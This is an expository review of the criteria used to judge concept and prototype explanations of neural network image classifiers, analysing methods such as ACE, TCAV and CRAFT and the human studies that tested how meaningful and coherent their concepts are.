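# Meaningfulness, coherency, importance and explicitness: criteria for judging concept and prototype explanations of neural networks

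## Concepts, prototypes and the two lists of criteria

A concept explanation accounts for a neural network's predictions in terms of things a person can recognise, such as stripes, wheels or the colour red. A prototype explanation compares the new input with a typical training example, or part of one, that represents some pattern. Researchers developed both mainly for image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "zebra" or "police van", and have since extended concept methods to text, video and graphs. An explanation of either kind can look convincing but misdescribe the model, or describe the model correctly but not help the reader understand it. The researchers who devised these methods therefore proposed criteria for judging them, and much of the vocabulary comes from two short lists. A 2019 paper on finding concepts automatically proposed meaningfulness, coherency and importance,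 and a 2018 paper on networks that explain themselves proposed explicitness, faithfulness and stability.

### Activations, and the trouble with pixels

An image classifier receives a picture as a long list of pixel values and returns a score for every class it knows. It computes these scores through a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called its activations. A layer with $m$ units produces $m$ activations per picture, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an $m$-dimensional space. Pictures with similar activations lie close together, and pictures that share a visible trait often lie on one side of a flat boundary. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple linear classifiers to find such boundaries. The colour classifiers were accurate at every depth of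 the network, while those for objects and people improved toward the later layers.

The coordinates mean nothing to a reader. Kim and colleagues described the difficulty as one of translating between two spaces. The model's state lies in a space $E_m$, whose axes are pixel values and activations, while people think in a space $E_h$, whose axes are the concepts they know. An interpretation is then a function $g: E_m \to E_h$. It need not explain every part of the model's state, and it will never cover every concept that people have.

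Saliency maps, a common older kind of explanation, do not attempt this translation. A saliency map shades each pixel of a picture by how much that pixel matters to the class score. One complaint is that each map covers only one picture. If the ears are bright in one cat's map and dim in another's, the maps don't show how much ears matter to the class "cat" as a whole. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, consider it infeasible for a person to look for a pattern across hundreds of maps. *CE-FAM* (2025) adds that the maps highlight regions but leave the interpretation to the user. A bright region over the door of a police van might mean that the lettering, the white paint or the shape of the panel matters.

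Some maps also seemed to depend little on the model. Kim and colleagues cite work in which a randomised network and a trained one produced similar maps, and other work in which shifting all the pixel values by the same amount changed the maps considerably, even though the picture's content stayed the same.

Their own experiment tested what people learn from the maps. They made a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong. They then ran the networks on pictures without captions to get an approximate ground truth, because a network that still did well must have relied on the picture. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each saw saliency maps for one of two of these networks and rated how much the picture and the caption mattered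 to it. The workers got the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

The two saliency methods did poorly in this test, which used an artificial task. The test does not show that people read concept scores any better, because the workers saw only saliency maps. Kim and colleagues compared the concept scores with the ground truth themselves. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) later wrote in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that people almost always chose correctly when they had the concept scores, but the original paper does not report that comparison.

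### What takes the place of pixels

People seldom understand a picture pixel by pixel. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give the example of a doctor examining a scan for cancer, who looks at how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is. Such properties are the natural units for an explanation. In this literature, a concept is any such unit larger than a pixel or a word, and people learn what it is through examples or a name.

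*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar samples that an algorithm finds, phrases from written descriptions of a class, and prototypes. Its running example is a bird classifier. A concept explanation might state that the presence of a beak led to the prediction "parrot". A prototype explanation would show a hooked beak from a training photograph and the part of the new picture that resembles it. Part-prototype networks build this comparison into the model and score an image by how closely its regions match learned prototypes.

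Prototypes can also show a concept that has no name. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained a network on handwritten digits with only a few concepts and showed each concept as a grid of the training digits that activated it most. One grid held mostly 7s with a diagonal stroke, and another held stylised 2s. For two digits that both contained a diagonal stroke, the concept shown by the 7s strongly supported the prediction. The concept shown by the 2s mattered for one digit and counted against the prediction for the other. Readers have to work out what the digits in a grid have in common, and even Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wrote only that the concept shown by the 7s "seems" to go with diagonal strokes.

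*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) links names more closely to examples. In its models, "red" is active exactly when some part of the image looks like prototype $x_1$ or prototype $x_2$, so a person can check whether those prototypes are red.

### How ACE finds concepts

In TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), the user supplies each concept by collecting example images. A few can be enough. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method, used 30 images per concept from a search engine and found that a network associated dumbbells with the arms that hold them. But users may not know which concepts to test, and *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) describes labelled collections of concept images as costly and subjective.

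Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim (2019) automated the search in *Automating interpretability*. Their method, ACE (automatic concept-based explanations, called DTCAV in an early draft), takes a trained network and one class and returns a set of concepts, each a group of image patches with a score. They applied it to the image classifier Inception-V3 for 100 classes, including "police van", from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

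The procedure starts with 50 training photographs of police vans. The SLIC segmentation algorithm, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, divides each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. A coarse segment can contain a whole door, while a fine one may contain a bit of lettering or road surface. Using several segment sizes helps because the same thing appears at different sizes in different photographs. This gives up to 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 for the class, before ACE removes near-duplicates by measuring how much segments overlap.

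ACE then enlarges each segment to the size of a full input image, fills the space around it with a uniform grey, and runs it through the network. The activations at a late layer, "mixed_8", turn each segment into a point, and the k-means clustering algorithm sorts the points into 25 groups by their distance from 25 centres. Segments that show the same kind of thing, such as tires or lettering, should land near each other. This requires that segments that are close together for the network also look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues cite evidence that they generally do, but concede that sometimes they don't.

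Next come the outliers. ACE keeps only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and it drops whole clusters that do not represent the class. If one photograph happens to include a lawn, its many patches of grass will form a tight cluster, though grass is no common feature of police vans. A cluster survives if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, or from more than a quarter if it has over 50 members, or from any number if it has over 100. (These sizes can only refer to the clusters before the trimming to 40.)

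Each surviving cluster then gets a TCAV score. A linear classifier learns to separate the cluster's activations from those of random images, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector. The score is the share of police-van pictures whose "police van" score would rise if their activations moved slightly along that vector. As one would hope, lettering on the van scored high and the asphalt under it did not. Results for other classes were less reassuring, since players' jerseys mattered more to "basketball" than the ball did, and the grass behind the European gallinule, a water bird, scored 0.73 while parts of the bird scored 0.46.

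Later papers criticize how ACE cuts out image segments and fills the space around them. *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) objects that SLIC works independently of the network, so ACE explains regions of the image rather than the model's internal concepts. It also objects that an isolated crop is unlike the complex images in the training data. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that the choice of fill colour can bias the result. The objection about regions is slightly overstated, since ACE uses the network's activations to cluster the segments and score the concepts. Still, ACE can only group the segments that SLIC produces.

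Later methods mostly kept the same overall procedure but changed its components. According to Poeta and colleagues, ICE replaces k-means with non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks activations down into additive parts, while CRAFT uses random crops instead of segments and repeats the search at several layers. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for transformers (the networks behind today's language models), describes sparse autoencoders as a common way to find concepts. These auxiliary networks represent activations using only a few active features at a time, and the user must still label the features and estimate how much each one matters. *ConEx* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting with written attributes for each class. It uses a segmentation model to look for them in the images and keeps those that appear often enough and cover enough of the object.

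### Where the criteria come from

The TCAV paper states four goals for a tool but lists no criteria for a good explanation. Accessibility means that the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. Customization means that the tool handles any concept, including ones nobody considered during training. Plug-in readiness means that it works on the model without changing it, and global quantification means that a single number can describe a whole class. A tool could meet all of these goals and still give a worthless answer, because even a few random images yield a vector. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and rejected concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. This test filters out noise but does not check whether the user's pictures of stripes show stripes. To check that, they sorted other pictures by their similarity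 to the vector and inspected the results.

A concept chosen by a person already has a meaning, but one chosen by an algorithm may not, so someone has to check. Ghorbani and colleagues set out three requirements for this and note that the list is not complete. Meaningfulness means that each example of a concept should make sense on its own, and that different people should give it similar meanings. A patch showing a tire meets this requirement, but a single grey pixel does not. Coherency means that the examples of a concept should look alike and differ from those of other concepts. Importance means that the model's correct prediction of the class should depend on the concept.

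Yeh and colleagues match these requirements to the steps of ACE. Segmentation is meant to make concepts meaningful, clustering to make them meaningful and coherent, and the TCAV score to ensure they are important. These steps do not guarantee that the concepts meet the requirements. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts with similarly high scores. Each group may look uniform, but most people would call all three "ocean", so they do badly on the part of coherency that requires concepts to differ.

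Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had drawn up their list a year earlier for a different purpose. They wanted to compare the explanations of their self-explaining neural network, which computes its prediction from concept values multiplied by relevance scores, with those of other methods, including saliency maps. Their criteria therefore apply to explanations in general, whatever units they use. Explicitness means that the explanation is immediate and understandable as delivered. Faithfulness means that the explanation's scores match what drives the model's output. Like importance, it concerns a relation to the model, but it is a property of the explanation rather than of a concept. An explanation that gives asphalt a low score for police vans is faithful if asphalt is in fact unimportant. Stability means that similar inputs receive similar explanations, so judging it requires more than one explanation.

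Some of these terms change meaning between papers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduce stability by asking how "coherent" explanations are for similar inputs, which is unrelated to whether a concept's examples belong together. They also set separate criteria for the concepts themselves. One of these, "grounding", requires concepts to have an immediate interpretation that people can understand, and it is closer to meaningfulness than anything on their main list. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, treat explicitness as another name for intelligibility. Poeta and colleagues combine the two lists in one sentence, replacing importance with relevance and omitting stability. *FACE* (2025) uses two criteria of its own, faithfulness and low complexity.

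The ACE paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, under the new title *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), and its reviewers disagreed about its list of criteria. One praised the criteria as nice and concise. Another found them "ill-defined, inconsistent, and overall vacuous", and pointed out that cars are a meaningful concept even though they can look very different from one another. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews called the criteria "somewhat vague". The car example is a weaker objection to ACE than it might be, because ACE uses patches, and patches of tire do look alike. But the objection holds for whole objects, where a concept can be meaningful without being coherent.

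The worry about what "meaning" requires has grown since then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different instances, whether or not people have a word for it. By that definition, a network can rely on a concept that fails the meaningfulness criterion, and researchers need to ask people whether they can make sense of a given concept.

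## Meaningfulness: do people see the same thing in a concept?

Ghorbani and colleagues' meaningfulness criterion has two parts. An example must make sense on its own, which one viewer can judge from a single segment. Different people must also give the concept similar meanings, which concerns the whole group of segments and takes at least two viewers to check.

Meaningfulness requires that each example makes sense on its own and that people agree on what the group means, and a concept can meet one requirement without the other. Suppose a cluster contains a wheel, a face and a piece of brick wall. Anyone can recognise each of them, but people asked to name the group will probably give different answers, or none. Forty tiny patches of brown fur might each look like a smear alone, but most people would recognise fur when they see the patches side by side. The two requirements therefore need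 different tests. To find out whether an example makes sense, a researcher would show one segment by itself and ask what it is. To find out whether people share a meaning, the researcher would ask several people to describe the group independently and compare their descriptions. In practice researchers have mostly shown people groups of examples, so the evidence is mainly about shared meaning.

### ACE's naming experiment

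Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 participants a questionnaire with four practice questions followed by 15 scored ones. Each question showed four segments of one ACE concept, with the photographs they came from, and four random segments from the same class. Participants chose the more meaningful option and described it in one word. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time (about 14.3 out of 15), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

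Random segments make the comparison easy. For police vans, they might show a bit of sky, half a headlight, some road and a pedestrian's leg. Four segments from one cluster usually look alike, because ACE clusters them by similarity. A participant could therefore choose correctly by noticing the repetition, without knowing what the segments showed, and might well choose four copies of the same grey blur too. So the 95.6% is better evidence that ACE's concepts are coherent than that they are meaningful. A harder test would compare the concept with four segments that look equally alike but cut across object boundaries.

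The one-word descriptions are better evidence of shared meaning. For each question, Ghorbani and colleagues counted how many people used the same word, treating synonyms as one word. On average, 56% of participants gave the most frequent word (55% in the figure caption), and the two most frequent words made up 77% of the descriptions. They took this as a sign that the concepts have consistent meanings across people.

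It is hard to know whether 56% is high. People choose different words even for things they all recognise, and the experiment did not include concepts chosen by humans, such as a set of photographs of stripes, to show how much agreement to expect. Ghorbani and colleagues did use human-labelled concepts for comparison when they tested coherency. The experiment also had only 15 scored questions, a small sample given that ACE forms up to 2,500 clusters for the 100 classes before it discards any.

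One question from the study shows how much depends on the way the answers are counted. Nineteen participants wrote "human" or "person", and eight wrote "face" or "head". If all 30 answered, three gave something else. The share of the most common answer, called the modal share, is 19 out of 30, or 63%. But the modal share does not measure how often two people agree with each other. If the other three answers all differ, the chance that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer is

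$$\frac{\binom{19}{2}+\binom{8}{2}}{\binom{30}{2}}=\frac{171+28}{435}\approx 46\%.$$

Most pairs of people therefore disagreed, even though most people gave the same answer. Pairs probably agreed even less often on the average question. If 17 of 30 participants give the top answer, six give the second and the other seven all give different ones, the shares are close to the study's averages, and two random participants agree 35% of the time.

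How synonyms are counted matters even more. The published totals do not separate "human" from "person" or "face" from "head", but suppose the answers split 10 to 9 and 4 to 4. If each word counts separately, the modal share drops to 33% and the agreement between pairs to 21%. One could also merge all four words, on the grounds that anyone who used them recognized parts of people in the patches. The modal share is then 27 of 30 participants, or 90%, and pairs agree 81% of the time.

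| How the answers are grouped | Modal share | Agreement between random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Every word separate (assumed split) | 33% | 21% |
| "Human" with "person", "face" with "head" | 63% | 46% |
| All four words together | 90% | 81% |

Merging "human" with "person" seems harmless, but merging "person" with "face" is riskier because the two words lead to different predictions about the network. A network that relies on faces may miss someone who has turned away from the camera, while one that relies on the whole body may not. These participants therefore disagreed about something that matters for explaining the model, even though they were all looking at people.

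### Scoring similar descriptions

A researcher can avoid deciding which words are synonyms by giving partial credit for similar ones. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, did this to test ICE, their modification of ACE. They turned each description into a vector $u_i$ with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from large amounts of text, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ participants who had described a concept:

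$$S=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}.$$

Identical descriptions score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. If every pair of different words scored exactly 0, $S$ would be the share of random pairs that match, like the 46% above.

Participants described concepts in one or two words of their own. Zhang and colleagues decided against giving them a list of labels because it could make concepts look more interpretable than they are. Someone who has no idea what a concept shows can still choose the closest label, and several people may choose the same one by elimination.

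The study divided 157 participants on Mechanical Turk among nine groups, one for each pairing of three concept extraction methods with three combinations of network and dataset. The methods were non-negative matrix factorisation (used by ICE), clustering as a stand-in for ACE, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Besides naming concepts, participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five concepts the region belonged to.

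The matching task separated the methods much more clearly than the descriptions did. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, participants matched 74% of regions correctly with factorisation, 66% with clustering and 38% with PCA. The similarity scores for the descriptions were 0.59, 0.56 and 0.52 respectively, and did not differ significantly. Similarity differed significantly only on a dataset of birds, where factorisation and clustering both scored 0.70 and PCA scored 0.59.

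The small gap between the scores for the PCA concepts and the others is more likely due to a compressed scale than to people really agreeing about them almost as well. GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, so "ear" and "nose" count as fairly similar even though they name different parts of a dog. Two participants who see different things in a concept can therefore still get a fairly high score, as long as both mention the animal's body.

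The scores also depend on which text vectors the researcher uses. *ConceptScope* (2025) compares two AI models' descriptions of the same image groups. For the same descriptions, the average similarity was 0.754 with one set of text vectors and 0.862 with another. A score of 0.59 is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline that uses the same vectors.

### Can people recognise a concept and tell it from others?

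Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) supplied such a baseline in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* by comparing names for the same concept with names for different concepts of the same class. They tested their method, HU-MCD, against ACE and an earlier method, MCD. MCD represents a concept by several directions in activation space and shows it as a heat map, which often looks blocky. HU-MCD keeps this representation but cuts up the images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a segmentation network trained on human-annotated outlines.

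The 41 participants each worked through 15 examples, one per method for each of five classes. Each example had a highlighted region and five candidate concepts, drawn at random from the class's ten most influential. Participants matched the region to the candidates, said which candidates they could recognise, and described those in one or two words.

Participants recognised only 46% of ACE's concepts, compared with 50% for MCD and 67% for HU-MCD. The figure for ACE looks far worse than the original 95.6%, but participants answered different questions in the two studies. A person can find four blurry patches more meaningful than a random assortment and still not recognise them. The choice of concepts may also have contributed. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that ACE sometimes returns meaningless or incoherent concepts, but report that no incoherent one ranked among the five most important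 for any of their 100 classes, whereas Grobrügge and colleagues drew from the top ten. Grobrügge and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because ACE competed with their own method.

*ConEx* compares its own method with ACE and MCD in a study with the same design and 58 participants. The results of both studies are below. Similarity within concepts should be high, because people should give the same concept similar names, and similarity between concepts should be low.

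| Study | Method | Recognisable concepts | Similarity within concepts | Similarity between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues | ACE | 45.66% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| | MCD | 50.34% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| | HU-MCD | 67.12% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| *ConEx* | ACE | 49.51% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| | MCD | 62.28% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| | ConEx | 70.48% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The gap between the two similarity scores is more informative than either score alone. In the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, MCD had a slightly higher similarity within concepts than ACE, but names for different MCD concepts were almost as similar as names for the same one (0.38 against 0.41). Participants could often recognise an MCD concept but couldn't say how it differed from the others, as would happen if three of the five candidates all looked like "dog". When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only concepts that a participant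 had described uniquely within the question, MCD's share of recognisable concepts fell from 50% to 38%, ACE's from 46% to 38%, and HU-MCD's from 67% to 61%.

Strictly speaking, this recount tests something that meaningfulness does not require. If everyone calls three concepts "dog", each has a shared meaning, but the concepts do not differ from each other, which is a problem of coherency. The similarity within concepts has a different weakness. Participants described only the concepts they recognised, so those who saw nothing in a concept are not counted in its score. If four people out of ten recognise a concept and all write "wheel", its similarity is a perfect 1. The percentage of recognisable concepts and the similarity of their names therefore need to be read together.

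There is also little data on each concept. With 41 participants and five ACE examples each, there were 205 ACE examples and 1,025 judgements of candidate concepts. Spread over ten concepts in each of ten classes, that is about ten judgements and fewer than five names per concept.

The *ConEx* results point the same way, but they are weaker confirmation than they seem. MCD's lead over ACE in recognisable concepts was 13 percentage points in *ConEx* and 5 points in the earlier study, yet the p-values (the chance of a gap at least that large if the methods were equally good) were almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.38. *ConEx* had more participants and a larger gap, so its p-value would normally be much smaller unless its answers varied far more. The two studies' p-values for the other comparisons are also close.

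*ConEx* also asked people to rate its sets of concepts for ten classes on a scale of 1 to 10. The sets scored 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.3 for clarity, but people did not rate other methods for comparison. The ratings also cannot show whether people see the same meaning in a concept, because two people can find it equally meaningful for different reasons.

### Naming, completing and finding the intruder

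Some networks learn their own concepts during training and base their predictions on them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called LCBM and compares its concepts with those of an earlier network, BotCL. Both represent a concept by the training images that activate it most. In a user study, 72 people each answered 18 questions, nine about each network.

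Participants answered three kinds of questions. In the first, they looked for the intruder among five images, four of which belonged to one concept. In the second, they saw four images of a concept and chose a fifth from several options, with the wrong options taken from other concepts. They could answer "none" in either of these tasks, but it counted as a mistake. In the third, they named the concept in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern" if they saw nothing in common.

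LCBM did better on all three, by up to 25 percentage points in finding the intruder, 64 points in completing the set and 0.35 in the similarity of names. De Santis and colleagues used a language model other than GloVe to turn names into vectors, so the 0.35 is not comparable with the similarities in the earlier studies.

People can answer "no pattern" when they don't see one, an option that ACE's experiment lacked. But if two people both give this answer and the researcher treats it like any other name, their similarity is 1, and a concept in which nobody sees a pattern gets a perfect score for meaningfulness. These answers therefore need to be counted separately.

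A correct answer to an intruder question is weaker evidence that people see the same concept than a shared name is. De Santis and colleagues explain that in one question, participants could identify the intruder either as the only bird or as the only animal with a black coat. Two people could therefore both answer correctly while disagreeing about what the other four images had in common, and asking them for a name would reveal the disagreement.

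### Comparing people's names with a machine's

Some newer methods name each concept automatically, which raises the question of whether people would choose the same name. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,192 concepts from an image model with a sparse autoencoder and gave each the closest name in a large vocabulary. They planned for five Mechanical Turk workers to name each of 908 concepts from the five images that activated it most, with the relevant regions highlighted. Another 92 questions showed random images as a control. Workers could answer "NA", and the researchers excluded those who did so for almost every question, leaving 107.

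The workers' names were closer to the assigned names than to names drawn at random from CFM's other concepts, and the difference was highly significant. But random names are a weak baseline, like the random segments used for ACE. If the assigned name is "sailboat" and the workers write "boat", "ship", "sea", "sail" and "harbour", all five will probably be closer to it than to a random name such as "zebra", even though the workers have not agreed on what the concept is. The comparison tests whether the machine's label is reasonable, but it provides little evidence about whether people share a meaning.

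Concepts that were active in many images scored slightly lower. Wittenmayer and colleagues suggest that general concepts are harder to label precisely because they cover more varied images. A naming test may therefore favour narrow concepts like "leatherback turtle" over broad ones like "animal", even if the model uses both.

### When people agree on the wrong feature

Meaningfulness concerns what people see in the examples, so a concept can pass every naming test while the network responds to something else in the same patches. For example, a large segment of grass around a bird has a bird-shaped hole where the bird was cut out. Thirty people might all write "grass", but the network may be responding to the hole's outline. Grobrügge and colleagues guard against this by shrinking any mask that covers more than a quarter of the image, so that a background segment does not reveal the shape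 of the object in front of it.

An importance score would not expose the mistake. If the outline of a bird raises the network's score for "bird", the concept will get a high importance score, and readers who think the concept is obviously grass will wrongly conclude that the network relies on the background.

ACE's naming experiment allowed for a similar mismatch. Participants saw each segment with the photograph it came from, whereas the network processed only the segment on a grey background when ACE assigned it to a cluster. A person could therefore call an ambiguous patch "human" because the photograph showed a human. Better segmentation does not solve this, because SAM's segments follow outlines drawn by people and are likely to be recognisable whatever the classifier has learned.

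One LCBM concept groups animals and objects that have dark backgrounds, and the network used it, together with a concept for facial features, to classify a picture of a cat. People can tell that the concept is about the background because the subjects vary. If the most active images had all happened to show cats, people would surely have named the concept "cat". Another concept, which De Santis and colleagues read as "truck", was also active for a picture of a turtle. They treat this as an error by the network, and note that the concept counted against the class "turtle". But the name may be wrong instead, because it comes from the images that activate the concept most, and these may reveal little about what activates it more weakly.

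To tell the explanations apart, a researcher has to vary the named feature and the suspected one separately, for example by showing the network a cat on a light background and a vase on a dark one. If the vase activates the concept and the cat does not, "cat" is the wrong name, however many people chose it. LCBM's completion task comes closer to this test than naming does, because participants must predict which other image belongs to the concept. But it would reveal the mistake only if the options included a cat on a light background, and De Santis and colleagues took their wrong options from other concepts without matching them on the named feature.

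## Coherency: do a concept's examples belong together?

Ghorbani and colleagues define a concept as coherent if its segments look similar to each other, and different from the segments of other concepts, when judged by a person.

The examples within each of ACE's three ocean concepts (wavy, calm and shiny water) are alike, but the concepts differ little from one another. The reverse would be a cluster of leftover segments from the police-van photographs, such as an antenna, a shop awning and a dog. These look different from the tires, lettering and road in the other clusters, but also from each other. K-means can produce such a cluster because it assigns every segment to a cluster, though ACE's later trimming removes many of the misfits.

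K-means does less to prevent near-duplicates. For segments with activations $x_i$ and overall mean $\bar{x}$, sorted into clusters with centres $c_k$ and $n_k$ members each,

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2=\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\lVert x_i-c_k\rVert^2+\sum_k n_k\lVert c_k-\bar{x}\rVert^2.$$

The left side is fixed, so when k-means reduces the spread within clusters (the first term on the right), it also pushes the centres away from the overall mean (the second term). This doesn't guarantee that the clusters differ from each other, because two centres can both be far from the mean and still be close together. If a class has many varied patches of sea, k-means may reduce the spread more by splitting them into three clusters than by giving something rarer its own cluster.

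Many tests check only whether a concept's examples are alike, not whether they differ from those of other concepts. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses a rubric that scores a concept from 1 to 10 by how consistently its active region shows the same thing across seven rows of images. A concept gets a 10 if every row fits, so three concepts for three kinds of water could each get a 10. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) tests the two conditions separately. Participants first rate how far a set of images shares a concept, and later say whether different sets show different concepts.

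### Finding the intruder

The usual test of coherency comes from research on topic models, which analyse a collection of documents and return a set of topics. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Researchers used to read a topic's most probable words and judge for themselves whether they made sense together. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) turned this into word intrusion, a task with right and wrong answers.

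"Reading Tea Leaves" took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder, shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong. The intruder had to be improbable in the topic, so that it was out of place, but probable in some other topic, so that people could not pick it out just because it was rare. Most people find the intruder easily in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they can only guess in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

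Chang and colleagues used the task to compare three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles. Eight Mechanical Turk workers answered each question. The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen text best, but workers did worst on its topics. For a newspaper topic that included "committee", "legislation" and "republican", seven of the eight workers wrongly chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words. When people agree on a wrong answer, they have probably found a member that does not fit, whereas scattered answers suggest that the members have nothing in common.

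Researchers have since applied the task beyond topic models. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls it the de facto test of whether the dimensions of word vectors are interpretable, and lets annotators mark when they hesitate between two words. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) uses it with highlighted passages. *An Image is Worth K Topics* (2025) uses it with sets of four images, but warns that it measures one notion of coherence and not whether a topic is meaningful.

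How similar a concept's examples must be depends on how finely people want to sort them. In *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), readers agreed that the words in some topics had a continuous meaning, but they also found several sub-themes and wanted to divide those topics. An intruder question avoids this problem because people only have to pick the item that fits worst.

### ACE's near-perfect score

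Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people 34 questions, each with six images, and had them pick the image that was "conceptually different from the rest". The first four questions were practice. Of the others, 15 used randomly chosen ACE concepts and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand in an existing dataset. Participants found the different image 99% of the time for ACE's concepts (14.9 out of 15) and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15). Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

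This is good evidence that the 15 ACE concepts have likeness, but not that they are more coherent than the hand-labelled ones. Each set of questions received 450 answers, so the averages correspond to about three errors for ACE and about 12 for the hand-labelled concepts. One confusing question about the hand-labelled concepts could explain the whole gap.

Scores this close to the maximum also make the test a poor way to rank methods (a ceiling effect). A method with much tighter clusters than ACE could get at most three more answers right. A somewhat worse method might score no lower, since people can still spot a patch of sky among five wheels when one of the wheels is half cut off.

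### Where the intruder comes from

The difficulty of a question depends on where its intruder comes from, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not say how they chose theirs. Suppose five segments show wavy water. Almost anyone will spot a sixth that shows a zebra's stripes, from another class. A piece of a boat from the same class of photographs should be only a little harder to spot. Calm water, from a sibling concept, is much harder, and people who notice it may doubt that it is a different concept. Chang and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with words, and told participants to go by meaning and ignore spelling and grammar.

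Only the calm water intruder tests whether the ocean concepts differ, and a random draw would rarely pick it. If a class has 25 concepts and three of them show ocean, an intruder drawn from the other 24 comes from another ocean concept one time in 12. If the draw covers all 2,500 clusters that ACE can form for 100 classes, the chance is below one in a thousand. ACE could therefore score 99% even if every class had near-duplicate concepts.

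The source of the intruder can also make a comparison between methods unfair. Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated topic model may have scored badly because it finds related topics, so the intruder sometimes came from a topic close to the one being tested. The model's topics may have been as coherent as those of the other models, but tested with intruders that were harder to spot.

A researcher could separate the two conditions by testing each concept several times with intruders from different sources. If people miss only intruders from a sibling, the concept is not different enough from that sibling. If they also miss intruders from an unrelated class, the concept's own examples are not alike enough.

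### A harder test for CRAFT

To test whether splitting a concept makes it more coherent, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, always took the intruder from the same class. A classifier's late layers bring all the images of a class together, so different things, such as a parachute's canopy and the sky behind it, may merge into one concept that nobody can interpret. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of image crops that most activate a concept and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer to get sub-concepts.

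The participants were 73 unpaid volunteers. Of these, 36 worked in machine learning and were recruited through an announcement at the researchers' own laboratory or company, and 37 had no machine learning expertise. Each participant answered 15 questions about concepts and 15 about sub-concepts, trying to find the intruder among five crops each time. In 15 further questions, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts and chose the group that suited it better. The table gives the results, with answer counts calculated from the percentages.

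| Task | Experts | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.19% (379 of 540) | 61.08% (339 of 555) |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.81% (404 of 540) | 67.03% (372 of 555) |
| Preferred the sub-concept | 76.1% (411 of 540) | 74.95% (416 of 555) |

These scores leave room for improvement, so the test can tell methods apart. They are also far below ACE's 99%, although guessing is easier with five images than with six. To allow for guessing, suppose that a person either sees the intruder, with probability $d$, or picks one of the $n$ images at random. The expected score is then

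$$p=d+\frac{1-d}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=\frac{np-1}{n-1}.$$

By this estimate, lay people saw the intruder in 51% of the questions about CRAFT's concepts and experts in 63%, while ACE's participants saw it in 99%. These figures are rough because real errors are not always random, as the "taxis" answers show.

The two studies don't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than CRAFT's. No participant in either study answered questions about both methods, the studies used different networks, and Ghorbani and colleagues may have used intruders that were easier to spot. ACE also shows segments, whereas CRAFT shows square crops, which can contain several things at once.

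Splitting concepts produced similar gains for lay people (5.9 percentage points, $p=0.043$) and experts (4.6 points, $p=0.18$). Only the gain for lay people was statistically significant, but this difference in significance doesn't show that splitting helps only them. Fel and colleagues don't say whether the intruder in a sub-concept question came from a sibling sub-concept or an unrelated concept. If it came from an unrelated concept, the gain shows only that the smaller groups are more uniform.

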